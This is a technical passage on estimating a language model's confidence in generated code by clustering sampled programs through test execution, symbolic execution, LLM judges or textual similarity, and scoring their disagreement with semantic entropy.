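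Researchers mostly exclude this situation. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* excludes tasks with more than one correct behaviour. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, assume one correct function per task when they prove that disagreement gives a lower bound on error. (The paper is also titled *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*.) Disagreement then always means that at least one program is wrong, whereas without that assumption A and B could both be acceptable to the person who wrote the prompt.

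### Where the inputs come from

The simplest source of inputs is a benchmark's own tests. HumanEval, the problem set from Chen and colleagues, has about eight test inputs per problem, and MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises from Google, has three. These inputs are valid but few, and a user's own programming task usually comes with none.

Fuzzing makes many inputs by randomly changing a few starting inputs, called seeds. A type-aware fuzzer changes the content of an input but keeps its type, so [4, 7, 9, 2] might become [4, 7, 9, 8] or [9, 2, 4, 7], but never a piece of text. Valentin and colleagues took this approach from EvalPlus, a 2023 method for testing generated code more thoroughly. Its mutations include altering values, shuffling lists and varying the format of strings. EvalPlus uses a language model to write the seeds, but Valentin and colleagues took theirs from the benchmarks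 because a model's programs might look better on inputs that the same model had written.

They then measured how often the programs disagreed when there was an error to find. For each task on which GPT-4o's ten programs made any mistake, they checked whether any disagreement appeared:

| Inputs per task | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 73% |
| 2,000 | 72% | 71% |
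| 5,000 | 74% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 74% | 72% |

Using a hundred times as many inputs raised the detection rate by only about six percentage points. On HumanEval, the differences above 1,000 inputs are probably noise, since two runs with the same settings gave 70% and 73%. Increasing the number of programs from 10 to 50, with 1,000 inputs, helped more. It raised the rate from 72% to 81% on MBPP and from 70% to 82% on HumanEval, but required five times as many model queries.

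Extra inputs help only a little because most differences between programs either show up quickly or depend on rare cases. The arithmetic is the same as for rare meanings among samples. If two programs differ on 10% of generated inputs, 100 independent inputs almost always reveal the difference. If they differ on 1%, it takes 299 inputs to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Ties in the second-largest task are even rarer. If the inputs are lists of five whole numbers drawn at random from 1 to 1,000, the largest value appears more than once in about 0.25% of them. Ten such lists have a 2.5% chance of separating A from B, and 1,000 lists have a 92% chance. The choice of mutations matters as well as the number of inputs, because a mutation that copies one item of a list over another would produce ties far more often.

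He and colleagues found no measurable benefit from increasing the number of inputs from ten to 1,000. They measured how well their scores ranked right and wrong programs, and rare differences may affect that ranking less than they affect the detection rate. But they used only 50 problems for this comparison, so they could easily have missed a small gain.

They also tested a fuzzer without seeds, which infers each argument's type from the function's type annotations or, if there are none, from argument names and hints in the prompt. It then draws inputs from a general distribution for that type. The AUROC of their two scores, which are based on distances between signatures, was 0.01 to 0.09 lower than with the seeded fuzzer, depending on the benchmark and programming language. This is a fairly small loss for a method that works on any task with a clear function signature.

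He and colleagues checked the quality of the seeded inputs by measuring how much of the programs' code they reached. On LiveCodeBench, the Python contest problems that Bouchard and colleagues also used, ten inputs per problem ran 92% to 94% of the lines and 87% to 89% of the branches. About 5% of the inputs were duplicates. Even high coverage doesn't guarantee that the inputs will separate programs that behave differently. A, B and C have one line each and no branches, so [1, 2, 3] covers all of their code without revealing any difference between them.

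A language model can write the test inputs. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* uses Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model from Alibaba, to write the tests for each problem in advance. A model given the prompt can write tests for special cases, such as an empty list or a tie, that random changes would rarely produce. Bouchard and colleagues warn that such tests may follow the same patterns as the model's solutions. If a model's programs don't account for ties, its tests may also leave them out, and the programs will then seem to agree.

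Clustering uses only a test's inputs, so a wrong expected output in a model-written test does no harm. When there are no existing tests, the most promising approach is probably the one in EvalPlus, where a model writes a few varied seed inputs and a fuzzer mutates them. Using a different model for the seeds than for the programs would reduce the risk that the programs and the test inputs miss the same case.

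### Crashes, time limits and invalid inputs

When an input makes a program crash, there must be a rule for comparing it with the others. He and colleagues record the type of error as the result, so two programs that raise an IndexError on the same input match on that input. Shi and colleagues treat a program that fails as equivalent to no other program, even if others fail in the same way. The choice can change the entropy considerably:

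| Ten programs | Same error counts as a match | Failed programs match nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Six agree, four raise the same error | 0.67 | 1.23 |
| All ten raise the same error | 0 | 2.30 |

Treating a failed program as matching no other program makes sense when choosing which program to use, because broken programs then cannot form a larger cluster than working ones. Matching failures by error type is closer to the definition of equivalent behaviour when measuring uncertainty, but it gives an entropy of zero if every program fails in the same way. A crash on a valid input is strong evidence of a bug, so software should report the crash rate alongside the entropy.

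Programs that Python cannot parse need particular care. In the experiment by Foodeei and colleagues, 410 of the 1,640 programs that Llama 3.1 8B wrote with ordinary sampling had syntax errors. If matching errors count as agreement, all such programs for a problem form one cluster, even when their text has nothing in common. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* considers only programs with valid syntax, but discarding the rest leaves some problems with fewer samples than others, so the maximum possible entropy varies between problems.

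A time limit is necessary because some programs never stop. Valentin and colleagues allow 60 seconds, Shi and colleagues ten seconds and He and colleagues 0.2 seconds per input. Running programs with a long limit can take a long time. At 60 seconds per input, a program that loops forever on 1,000 inputs would take almost 17 hours. With a short limit, a correct but slow program gets a different signature from a correct and fast one. That difference matters in a contest with strict time limits, but usually not in a script that runs once a week.

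He and colleagues also tried limits of 0.1 and 0.3 seconds. Fewer than 2% of the problems had any timeouts, yet AUROC was about 0.02 higher at 0.2 seconds than at either of these limits. It is hard to see why a middle value should be best, so this is weak evidence for choosing 0.2 seconds. A program that takes close to the limit may finish in one run and time out in the next, depending on how busy the machine is.

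Invalid inputs can split programs that are equivalent on every valid input. One LiveCodeBench exercise asks for the sum of a list of numbers after replacing all the digits in each number with its largest digit, so that 523 becomes 555. When He and colleagues sampled ten programs for it, all ten were correct for positive numbers. Eight take the largest character in the written number, and two first convert each character to a digit. The fuzzer produced a negative number, and those two crashed because a minus sign is not a digit. The other eight treat the minus sign as another digit and turn −52 into 555, which is not a sensible answer either. This split gives an entropy of 0.50, although the program that the model would have shown the user passed every test.

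The best protection is a precise description of the valid inputs, for example that all numbers are positive, but many prompts don't contain one. Another option is to drop inputs on which every program crashes. These made up between 10% and 15% of the inputs in the LiveCodeBench experiment, and He and colleagues point out that they add nothing to the clustering. Dropping inputs on which only some programs crash is riskier. In the second-largest example, it would remove [3, 3], which may be a valid input that B cannot handle.

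### Results that differ only in form

Even on valid inputs, two correct programs can return slightly different results. Computers store most decimal fractions approximately, so the order of a calculation can affect the last digits. In Python, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding them from right to left gives 0.6. An exact comparison puts the two programs in different clusters.

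One remedy is to count two numbers as equal if they differ by less than a small tolerance, but equality is then no longer transitive. With a tolerance of 0.01, 1.000 matches 1.008 and 1.008 matches 1.016, but 1.000 does not match 1.016, so the clusters may depend on the order of the programs, as they did with an unreliable entailment judge. Rounding every result before comparing signatures keeps the relation transitive but can separate numbers that are almost equal. To two decimal places, 0.1249999 becomes 0.12 and 0.1250001 becomes 0.13. Rounding to many more digits than the task requires, but fewer than the computer stores, makes this unlikely. NaN, the value for an undefined numerical result, also needs a rule because Python does not treat it as equal to itself.

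The same kind of decision arises for other types of output. Python treats the list [1, 2] and the tuple (1, 2) as different, although a user might accept either. If a task is to return a collection of names in any order, sorting them before the comparison removes a difference that doesn't matter. But if the task is to rank the names, sorting would hide any mistakes in the order.

Programs that use random numbers can give different results each time they run. Setting the random number generator to the same starting state makes each program repeatable, but two correct programs for shuffling a list may still produce different orders because they use the random numbers differently. Running a program twice on the same input shows whether its output is stable. If it isn't, comparing individual outputs is the wrong way to decide whether that program belongs in the same cluster as another.

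Side effects are changes that a program makes besides returning a result. A program that runs `xs.sort()` and returns `xs[-2]` gives the same result as A but leaves the original list sorted. If the software then passes that list to the next program, that program receives the wrong input. Each run should therefore start with fresh copies of the input and any files or databases. The signature should also include the final state of the list if other code will use the list afterwards, which would put this program and A in different clusters.

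Some programs are too difficult to run safely. For operating system commands, Shi and colleagues compared the text of the commands instead of running them. Their selection method still worked fairly well, but textual overlap is a much weaker test of equivalence, for the same reasons that CodeBLEU is. Bouchard and colleagues mention private databases and missing software libraries as other obstacles to running code. These obstacles are among the reasons to use a language model as the judge.

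### Tasks with many valid outputs

Matching outputs fails more seriously when a task has many correct answers. Suppose a program must return the positions, counting from 0, of two different items in a list that add up to a target. For the list [2, 1, 3, 2] and the target 4, (0, 3) and (1, 2) are both correct. A program that tries every pair in order finds (0, 3). A program that reads the list once and stores the items it has read finds (1, 2). A program that doesn't check that the two items are different returns (0, 0), using the first 2 twice. If five of ten samples are the first program, four the second and one the third, output matching gives an entropy of 0.94, although nine of the ten are correct.

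He and colleagues faced this problem with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 larger tasks that involve software libraries, side effects, random operations and often a range of valid outputs. They replaced output matching with predicates, which are true-or-false conditions taken from the specification. Programs belong to the same cluster if they satisfy the same predicates. In the example, two suitable predicates are that the positions differ and that their items add up to the target. The nine correct programs satisfy both and form one cluster, while the faulty program violates the first. The entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.33.

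The signature now consists of true and false values instead of outputs:

| Result | Positions differ | Items add up to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | true | true |
| (1, 2) | true | true |
| (0, 0) | false | true |

To find inputs that show which predicates a program violates, He and colleagues use whitebox fuzzing. A whitebox fuzzer examines the conditions at a program's branches and constructs inputs that lead to other branches, so it can reach cases that random changes rarely produce. The paper does not explain how the predicates are obtained, which is the hardest part of applying the method to a new task. Someone has to write them or extract them from the prompt, and a language model that does this may repeat any misreading of the specification it made when writing the programs.

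Predicates that are too weak merge programs that should be separate. If the only predicate were that the items add up to the target, all ten programs would satisfy it and the entropy would be zero. If the predicates covered the whole specification, there would be little need for entropy, because one could check each program against them directly and reject those that failed. Clustering by predicates is therefore most useful when the known conditions rule out some mistakes but not all. It worked less well on BigCodeBench than output matching did on simpler benchmarks, though the BigCodeBench tasks are also much harder.

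### Too few inputs or too strict a comparison

Too few test inputs make the model look more certain than it is, as the input [1, 2, 3] did in the second-largest example. If the programs are deterministic, all inputs are valid and outputs are compared correctly, adding an input can split a cluster but never merge two, so it never lowers the entropy. The entropy from any finite list of inputs is therefore at most the entropy the same programs would have under exact functional equivalence.

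A comparison that is too strict can put equivalent programs in different clusters because of decimal rounding, an irrelevant difference in order, an invalid input or a second valid output. The model then looks less certain than it is. Adding inputs makes this worse, because each one is another chance for an irrelevant difference. If two correct programs differ in the last decimal place on 5% of inputs, ten inputs will separate them about 40% of the time, and 100 inputs about 99% of the time. It is therefore worth checking the comparison rule by hand on a few clusters before adding thousands of inputs.

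Which error is worse depends on how one uses the score. A missed difference can lead a user to accept a faulty program, while a false difference leads them to review a good one. Both errors can also occur on the same problem and partly cancel out, so a plausible entropy doesn't show that the clusters are right.

Better inputs cannot reveal a mistake that every program shares. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* measured how often this happens by clustering six programs per problem on LiveCodeBench's own hidden tests, which are much more thorough than a typical list of inputs. Among easy problems for which at least three of the six programs were wrong, at least five behaved identically and incorrectly on 31% of problems for GLM4-9B, an open model from Zhipu AI, and 49% for Qwen3-8B. The entropy in such cases is at most 0.45, the value for a five-to-one split.

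## Clustering programs by symbolic execution or by a language model's judgement

A list of test inputs reveals a difference between two programs only if it contains an input on which they differ. Symbolic execution searches for such an input by working through the conditions in the code. Sharma and David used it to cluster programs, while Bouchard and colleagues had a language model read the programs and judge whether they were equivalent.

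### Searching for an input that separates two programs

Suppose an online shop charges 495 cents for delivery and delivers large orders free. Two programs calculate the charge from the order's total in cents:

```python
def delivery_a(total: int) -> int:
    if total > 5000:
        return 0
    return 495

def delivery_b(total: int) -> int:
    if total >= 5000:
        return 0
    return 495
```

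They disagree only when the total is exactly 5,000. If we draw 1,000 totals at random from 0 to 99,999, the chance that 5,000 is among them is only about 1%.

Symbolic execution runs a program on a symbol instead of a number. Here the symbol $t$ stands for any whole number. At the line `if total > 5000`, $t$ could satisfy the condition or not, so the tool follows one branch and later returns to follow the other. For each path through the program, it records the conditions that lead there (the path constraint) and the result, written in terms of $t$ where necessary. Each of our functions has two paths, which gives four combinations:

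| Path in `delivery_a` | Path in `delivery_b` | Totals that follow both | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t > 5000$ | $t \geq 5000$ | Above 5,000 | 0 and 0 |
| $t > 5000$ | $t < 5000$ | None | – |
| $t \leq 5000$ | $t \geq 5000$ | Only 5,000 | 495 and 0 |
| $t \leq 5000$ | $t < 5000$ | Below 5,000 | 495 and 495 |

An SMT solver automates this reasoning by searching for values that satisfy a list of constraints. For the third row, it would search for a $t$ that is at most 5,000 and at least 5,000 and for which the two functions return different results. It would return 5,000, a counterexample to the claim that the functions are equivalent. For the other rows, it would prove that no counterexample exists. Tests could not prove this, because there are infinitely many totals. The solver can also return "unknown" when the constraints are too hard for it.

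Sharma and David used CrossHair, an open-source tool for Python that relies on Microsoft's Z3 solver. According to CrossHair's *How Does It Work?*, the tool calls the function with an object that behaves like an ordinary number, string or list but holds an expression for the solver. When Python has to evaluate a condition as true or false, CrossHair uses Z3 to check whether both outcomes are possible. If they are, it picks one at random, adds it to the constraints and continues. It records these choices so that later calls can take other paths.

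*The Details*, CrossHair's guide to its command for comparing two functions, gives a less obvious example. Both functions are meant to remove the item at position `i` from a list `a`. One runs `a[i:i+1] = []`, and the other joins the part before the item to the part after it. They differ only when `i` is −1, which in Python means the last item. Given the list [9, 0], one function leaves it unchanged and the other turns it into [9, 9, 0], so both are wrong. Neither function returns anything, but CrossHair finds the difference because it also compares the arguments after each call.

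### Sharma and David's algorithm

Loops make an exhaustive search impractical. The function `count_a` from the airline exercise takes one of two branches for every passenger, so a list of $n$ valid records has $2^n$ paths, and lists of up to ten records have 2,047 in total. There is no limit to the length of the list, so the search could go on forever. Sharma and David therefore define a bounded check, which looks for counterexamples only up to a certain depth. Their clustering algorithm works as follows:

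1. Put each invalid program in a cluster of its own.
2. Compare every pair of valid programs with CrossHair.
3. If CrossHair finds no counterexample before the time limit, treat the pair as equivalent.
4. Enforce transitivity. If $a$ matches $b$ and $b$ matches $c$, put all three in the same cluster.

Under the first rule, as in Shi and colleagues' method, five programs that Python cannot parse get the maximum entropy instead of zero.

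Sharma and David sampled five programs per problem. They allowed CrossHair five seconds for each condition, five seconds for each path, and ten seconds for each pair of programs. By default, CrossHair limits a path to the square root of the limit for a condition, which would be 2.2 seconds here. With both limits at five seconds, a single difficult path can use up all the time for a condition. Comparing all ten pairs of five programs takes up to 100 seconds, and comparing all 45 pairs of ten programs takes up to 450 seconds.

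### What happens when time runs out

Treating a timeout as a match makes the model look more certain than it is, and transitivity can make the error much larger. Suppose CrossHair finds a counterexample for programs $a$ and $b$ but runs out of time comparing each of them with $c$. The algorithm then puts all three in one cluster, even though the counterexample shows that $a$ and $b$ behave differently.

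For example, five programs that all behave differently should have an entropy of 1.61. If CrossHair has an independent 50% chance of missing the difference between each pair, the probability that false matches link all five into one cluster, reducing the entropy to zero, is 71%. If the chance of a miss is 20%, that probability is 8%.

Timeouts are probably most common on difficult problems, where the model also makes the most mistakes. In Sharma and David's experiments, the programs written by GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct averaged 13 lines on easy problems and 22 on hard ones, while the share of test cases passed fell from 47% to 18%. Timeouts could therefore lower the entropy where it most needs to be high. Entropy was still correlated with correctness about as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones, so it evidently kept much of its predictive value despite the timeouts. Sharma and David do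 not report how many pairs of programs timed out.

We can reduce the problem by running all the other programs on each counterexample that CrossHair finds. For $a$, $b$ and $c$, the results of $a$ and $b$ differ on the counterexample, so $c$ must disagree with at least one of them. This adds only a few ordinary runs and prevents the algorithm from merging programs that give different results on a known input.

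Distinguishing a timeout from a completed search also helps. For some pairs, CrossHair reports that it has exhausted all the paths and that the functions are likely the same. For others, it reports only that it found no differences. In the guide's example, which replaces a short loop that finds the longest string in a list with a single call to Python's `max`, CrossHair stopped after 15 iterations without finding a difference, and its output suggested trying for longer.

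When some pairs are undecided, we can compute the entropy twice, once with those pairs merged and once with them separate. Suppose three of five programs are likely the same after a full search, and every other pair is undecided. Merging the undecided pairs gives an entropy of 0, and keeping them separate gives clusters of three, one and one, with an entropy of 0.95. The true value lies in this range if the completed searches are right. A range this wide indicates that we have learned little about the problem from the checker.

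### Programs that symbolic tools handle badly

CrossHair's guide recommends applying the tool to the smallest possible piece of logic, because it is unlikely to find differences in complex code. CrossHair also requires type annotations such as `total: int`, because the type determines which kind of symbolic object to pass in. Sharma and David print functions that have no annotations, and they do not explain how they dealt with this requirement.

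CrossHair also has trouble with some short programs. According to its *Limitations*, it can analyse only deterministic code, so it cannot compare two programs that use random numbers. It may misjudge code that checks whether two variables refer to the same object in memory, and it does not analyse functions defined inside other functions. It also has difficulty with Python libraries written in C, because its symbolic objects imitate Python values. CrossHair runs the code it analyses, and its protection against disk and network access is imperfect, so it needs a sandbox, as ordinary testing does.

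Even a completed search can be misleading. A discussion in CrossHair's GitHub repository describes an object whose method adds 2 to a number in one version of the code and 4 in another. CrossHair compared two functions that called this method and reported that they were likely the same, because it had built one object and passed it to both functions, so both used the same version of the method. Comparing the two methods directly revealed the change.

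The tool can also separate programs that belong in the same cluster. One CrossHair release fixed an error that could make it treat equivalent sets as different. More generally, the solver may choose any value of the right type, including values that the task rules out, such as the sixteen-character record that separates `count_a` from `count_b`. Annotating the input as a list of strings does not exclude that record. Random tests might never produce it, but the solver searches specifically for inputs on which the programs differ.

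Slow comparisons matter less when they are needed only for training. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) clustered sampled programs by symbolic execution to get training labels for semantic entropy probes. The trained probes do not need the solver, but any clustering errors remain in the labels. The scores correlated only weakly with correctness, and the experiment cannot show how much of this was due to the clustering.

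### Equivalence proofs for circuits, theorems and queries

Formal equivalence checking is more established for digital circuits than for Python. A circuit has a fixed number of wires and memory bits, so the halting problem doesn't arise, although a proof can still take too long. *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark for circuit designs written by language models, uses a solver to determine whether any input could make a generated design and a reference design produce different outputs. For circuits with memory, the check covers sequences of states up to a limited length.

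Comparing a design with a reference measures correctness, because the reference is known to be right. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes this as the more common use of equivalence checkers in work with language models. It also covers models trained to predict equivalence, which serve mainly as filters before a formal check because their predictions are not guaranteed to be correct.

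*NoTB* (2026) uses formal checks to cluster samples without a reference. It collects circuit designs in the Verilog language from several families of models and groups two designs only if a checker proves that they are equivalent for all input sequences. If the checker times out, the designs stay separate, which makes the models look less certain. Sharma and David instead group undecided pairs, which makes a model look more certain. *NoTB*'s score is the number of model families in the largest cluster rather than an entropy, so if that cluster contains six designs from three families, the score is three. Requiring more families to agree reduces the number of designs that the method accepts but raises confidence in each one. Models from different families may be less likely to repeat the same mistake than samples from one model.

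Theorem provers can similarly group formal mathematical statements by equivalence. In *Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024), a model translates a mathematical statement into a formal language several times. Two translations are equivalent if their premises are logically equivalent and their conclusions are too. Each translation's score is the share of translations in its equivalence class. Matching variables between two translations is still difficult, much like matching arguments between two programs.

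For database queries, other methods seem more common. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) divides confidence estimation into methods based on agreement among samples, on token probabilities and on executing the queries. Its ways of measuring agreement include embeddings and clustering. None of the three types of method relies on formally proving that two queries return the same rows from every possible database.

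### Functional entropy

Bouchard and colleagues replace the solver with a language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. They generate one program by always taking the most likely next token and sample ten more at temperature 1. The clustering is greedy, like the entailment algorithm for short answers. The original program starts the first cluster, and Gemini compares each later program with only the first member of each cluster.

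Functional entropy is the entropy calculated from the fraction of the eleven programs in each cluster. Unlike entailment, functional equivalence is symmetric, so each comparison takes one call to the judge instead of two. The procedure needs 10 calls if all eleven programs match, at most 27 if they form three clusters, and 55 if they all differ. With five samples besides the original program, it needs between 5 and 15 calls.

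The prompt includes the two programs and a definition of equivalence, but not the task the programs are meant to solve. It defines Python and Java programs as equivalent if they would produce the same outputs for the same inputs. However, it also lists "minor variations in edge case handling" among the differences the judge should accept, which contradicts the definition. A strict judge would separate `delivery_a` from `delivery_b`, but a judge following this instruction could reasonably put them in the same cluster.

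In the exercise on finding the second-largest value, the ten programs had an entropy of 0.90, mostly because they treat ties differently. If the judge ignores ties as an edge case, it puts nine programs in one cluster and one in another, and the entropy is 0.33. The lower value is preferable if ties never occur in practice, but it hides a real ambiguity if they do. The judge cannot determine whether ties occur unless it is given the task.

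The prompt for SQL is stricter. Two queries are equivalent only if they return exactly the same result on any valid database, though the order of the rows may not matter. The prompt says to ignore order unless both queries sort their rows, but later says not to ignore it if either query does. These instructions conflict when only one query sorts its rows, and the judge could follow either.

Judging adds little to the cost when an expensive model writes the programs. For GPT-4o's SQL queries, ten samples cost about $0.41 per problem, and the judgements added between $0.003 and $0.016. But for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's Python programs, the samples cost $0.005 and the judgements between $0.009 and $0.050, up to ten times as much.

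### How often the judge is wrong

Bouchard and colleagues checked the judge's clusters by running the programs. For Python, they compared outputs directly on 444 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, leaving out cases with runtime errors. For SQL, they knew only whether each query had passed or failed against the reference solution.

They measured both kinds of clustering error, grouping programs that behave differently and separating equivalent ones. They called a cluster of at least two programs pure if all its members gave the same results. To find equivalent programs that the judge had separated, they grouped Python programs by their outputs, found the largest judge cluster within each group, and counted the programs outside it as wrongly split off. For SQL, they treated all the correct queries for a problem as one group.

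| Programs | Pure clusters | Equivalent programs split off |
|---|---|---|
| Python by Gemini-2.5-Pro | 96.1% | 10.3% |
| Python by GPT-4o-mini | 96.1% | 17.9% |
| SQL by Gemini-2.5-Pro | 96.7% | Up to 45.1% |
| SQL by GPT-4o-mini | 93.1% | Up to 42.4% |

Purity on Python fell slightly, to 94.7% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 93.5% for GPT-4o-mini, when the clusters included programs with runtime errors and matching error types counted as the same result.

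The high purity is more informative for GPT-4o-mini than for Gemini-2.5-Pro. A judge that called every pair equivalent would still produce a pure cluster whenever all eleven programs were right, which must happen often for Gemini-2.5-Pro because its pass@1 is 0.91. GPT-4o-mini solved only about half the Python problems, so keeping its clusters pure requires telling many wrong programs apart. The SQL purity is less reliable because two queries that fail for different reasons count as a match.

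The rates in the last column are probably too high. Programs with the same outputs on a finite set of tests may still differ on other inputs, in which case the judge was right to separate them. This matters most for SQL, where two correct queries may return the same rows from the test database but different rows from another. The SQL prompt instructs the judge to separate such queries. The figures therefore do not establish that the judge is less accurate on SQL than on Python.

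Splits on this scale can change the entropy considerably. When eleven programs all behave alike, the correct entropy is zero. If the judge splits off two of them, the entropy rises to 0.47 if those two stay together, or 0.60 if each gets its own cluster. If it splits off five, the entropy is between 0.69 and 1.42, depending on how those five are grouped. For SQL in particular, a high functional entropy may reflect different ways of writing the same query.

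Bouchard and colleagues consider false matches the more serious error and describe false splits as conservative. This ranking is reasonable if a person reviews every flagged program, but if a system discards flagged programs automatically, false splits would make it throw away good ones.

### Weaker judges and a different order

The choice of judge had a fairly small effect on the AUROC of functional entropy. Replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash with the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite changed it by at most 0.012 in four tests, two on Python and two on SQL. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it fell by up to 0.023 on Python and 0.034 on SQL. The AUROC of a simpler score, the share of samples that the judge labels equivalent to the original program, fell by as much as 0.065. This score is probably more sensitive to the choice of judge because it depends on individual judgements about one program, whereas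 the entropy depends on the whole set of clusters.

Greedy clustering also depends on the order of the samples when the judge's answers are not transitive. To measure the effect, Bouchard and colleagues shuffled the samples for 100 problems ten times and repeated the judgements. The AUROC of functional entropy ranged from 0.89 to 0.94 for Gemini-2.5-Pro on Python, and varied by 0.02 or 0.03 in the three other combinations of model and language. Gemini-2.5-Pro writes only around nine wrong programs in a sample of 100 Python problems, so a few changes in rank can move the AUROC noticeably.

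Some of this variation must come from the judge giving different answers about the same pair of programs from one run to the next. The share of samples equivalent to the original program doesn't depend on the order of the samples, yet on SQL its AUROC varied by 0.05 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 0.06 for GPT-4o-mini. Storing the judge's first answer for each pair would make the results reproducible, though not more accurate.

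### Static measures of similarity

Static measures, such as CodeBLEU and code embeddings, compare the text or structure of programs without running them or asking a judge.

HonestCoder, the system that Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs*, introduced, combines four such measures:

$$\text{Sim} = \alpha\,\text{Sim}_{\text{text}} + \beta\,\text{Sim}_{\text{syntax}} + \gamma\,\text{Sim}_{\text{flow}} + \delta\,\text{Sim}_{\text{embed}}$$

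The text measure compares sequences of one, two, three and four tokens and takes the geometric mean of the four overlaps. The syntax measure is the share of one program's syntax subtrees that also appear in the other. The data-flow measure is the same share for links between variables, where one variable gets its value from another. The embedding comes from the last layer of a 6.7-billion-parameter code model. HonestCoder tunes the four weights on problems with known outcomes, so unlike semantic entropy, it needs labelled data.

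HonestCoder samples 20 programs and averages the similarity over all 380 ordered pairs. It uses both orders because a short program may be contained almost entirely in a long one but not the reverse. The average serves as the confidence score, without clustering the programs or computing entropy. Li and colleagues report that the method adds about 0.4 seconds per problem, but sampling 20 programs takes much more computation than sampling one, even in parallel.

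Like CodeBLEU, these measures can miss a small edit that changes what a program does. If we give the two delivery functions the same name and count each word, number and symbol as a token, they have 19 tokens each and differ in one. Their text similarity is 0.85, although one charges for an order of exactly 5,000 cents and the other does not. Changing `a - b` to `b - a` reverses the sign of the result without changing which variables it depends on.

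Similarity can still predict errors, because when a model is uncertain how to solve a problem, its programs tend to differ in structure as well as behaviour. On Python, HonestCoder had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.74 for predicting whether any of five attempts would pass. CodeBLEU did about as well as functional entropy in Bouchard and colleagues' Java experiment. These measures therefore work better as rough confidence scores than as tests of whether two programs are equivalent.

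### Choosing a judge

These clustering methods can be combined. He and colleagues point out that their scores work with any procedure that groups programs by behaviour. It makes sense to run the programs first, because two programs that behave differently on a valid input are not equivalent. If this sorts ten programs into clusters of six, three and one, only the 18 pairs within clusters, out of 45 in total, still need a symbolic check. Any counterexample from that check can be added to the test inputs. Bouchard and colleagues suggest a similar combination for future work, in which a language model proposes the clusters and generated tests check its uncertain judgements.

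| Judge | What it needs | Which way it errs | Cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Runnable programs, a sandbox and valid inputs | Merges programs if the inputs miss their differences; splits them if an input is invalid or the comparison is too strict | About 2.7 seconds for ten programs and ten inputs in He and colleagues' test | Whenever the programs can run safely |
| Symbolic execution | Short, deterministic programs with typed arguments, and a sandbox | Merges programs at a timeout under Sharma and David's rule; splits them on invalid inputs | Up to 10 seconds per pair, or 450 seconds for ten programs | For boundary cases in small functions, preferably after execution |
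| Language model | The programs' text and a capable model | Mostly splits equivalent programs, especially in SQL; may merge programs that differ only in edge cases | 10 to 55 calls for eleven programs, or about $0.001 to $0.05 | When databases, libraries or a sandbox are unavailable |
| Static similarity | The programs' text and a parser or embedding model | Rates small but important edits as similar, and different algorithms as dissimilar | About 0.4 seconds for 20 programs in HonestCoder | For a rough ranking when running code and extra model calls are both impractical |

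## Scoring the disagreement among programs

Once an equivalence judge has sorted the programs into clusters, discrete semantic entropy depends only on the size of each cluster. It ignores the probability the model assigned to each program and how much the clusters differ in behaviour. For programs, using the probabilities does more harm than good, but several newer scores use the differences in behaviour.

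### Likelihood weights for long programs

For short answers, weighting clusters by likelihood made little difference on average. But the programs in Sharma and David's experiments averaged about 200 tokens, and small differences per token compound over that length. Suppose the typical token has a probability of 0.95 in one program and 0.90 in another. The first program is 1.3 times as probable as the second if both have five tokens, but about 50,000 times as probable if both have 200, so it gets almost all the weight. The difference may come from an unusual variable name or a comment, neither of which affects what the program does.

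The three programs that codegen-6B-mono wrote for the airline exercise show the effect. All three read the wrong digits, and no two behave alike. Their log-probabilities are −442.5, −850.4 and −917.7, or probabilities of about $10^{-192}$, $10^{-369}$ and $10^{-399}$. Double-precision arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers below about $10^{-324}$, so the last two become zero. If this happens to every program for a problem, rescaling the probabilities divides zero by zero and gives NaN. Sharma and David had to leave out their unnormalised scores for this reason. Subtracting the largest log-probability from all of them first avoids the NaN, but the second program would still have only about $10^{-177}$ times the weight of the first.

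The weights that Sharma and David give for the three programs are 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. (They do not spell out the calculation, but dividing each log-probability by about 52 before rescaling reproduces these values.) The uncertainty then depends heavily on the formula:

| Calculation | Score |
|---|---|
| Shannon entropy with these weights | 0.005 |
| Shannon entropy with equal weights | 1.10 |
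| Sharma and David's formula with these weights, base-10 logarithms | 7.4 |

The first calculation makes a model that wrote three different wrong programs look almost certain. The weights also conflict with the sample, because if they were the model's real probabilities for the three behaviours, three independent samples would all behave differently only about once in four million attempts.

Equal weights avoid this because sampling already accounts for probability. More probable behaviours come up more often, so a behaviour's share of the samples estimates its total probability across all the programs that produce it, including those that were not sampled. The likelihood of a sampled program covers only that program.

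Sharma and David's own formula is

$$H(C \mid x) = -\sum_{c \in C} \log \tilde p(c \mid x)$$

where $\tilde p$ is the cluster's weight. It lacks the factor $\tilde p$ in front of the logarithm, so it adds up the surprise of each cluster instead of averaging it. This is the 2023 estimator for short answers without the division by the number of clusters, and it has the same fault: the rarest clusters contribute the most. Three equally likely clusters would score only 1.4, so the formula ranks an even three-way split far below the lopsided distribution.

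With equal weights, the missing factor matters much less. Five programs can be split into clusters in seven size patterns, and the formula ranks these in the same order as Shannon entropy, except that it puts four-one above three-two and three-one-one above two-two-one. The resulting score is close to a count of clusters. Equal weights also did about as well as length-normalised ones in Sharma and David's tests, so they are the safer default.

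### How far apart the behaviours are

If ten programs form clusters of six, three and one, the entropy is 0.90 whether the clusters disagree on one input in a hundred or on all of them. He and colleagues therefore measure a distance between clusters, the average cost of their differences over the $N$ test inputs:

$$d_{ij} = \frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_N}{N}$$

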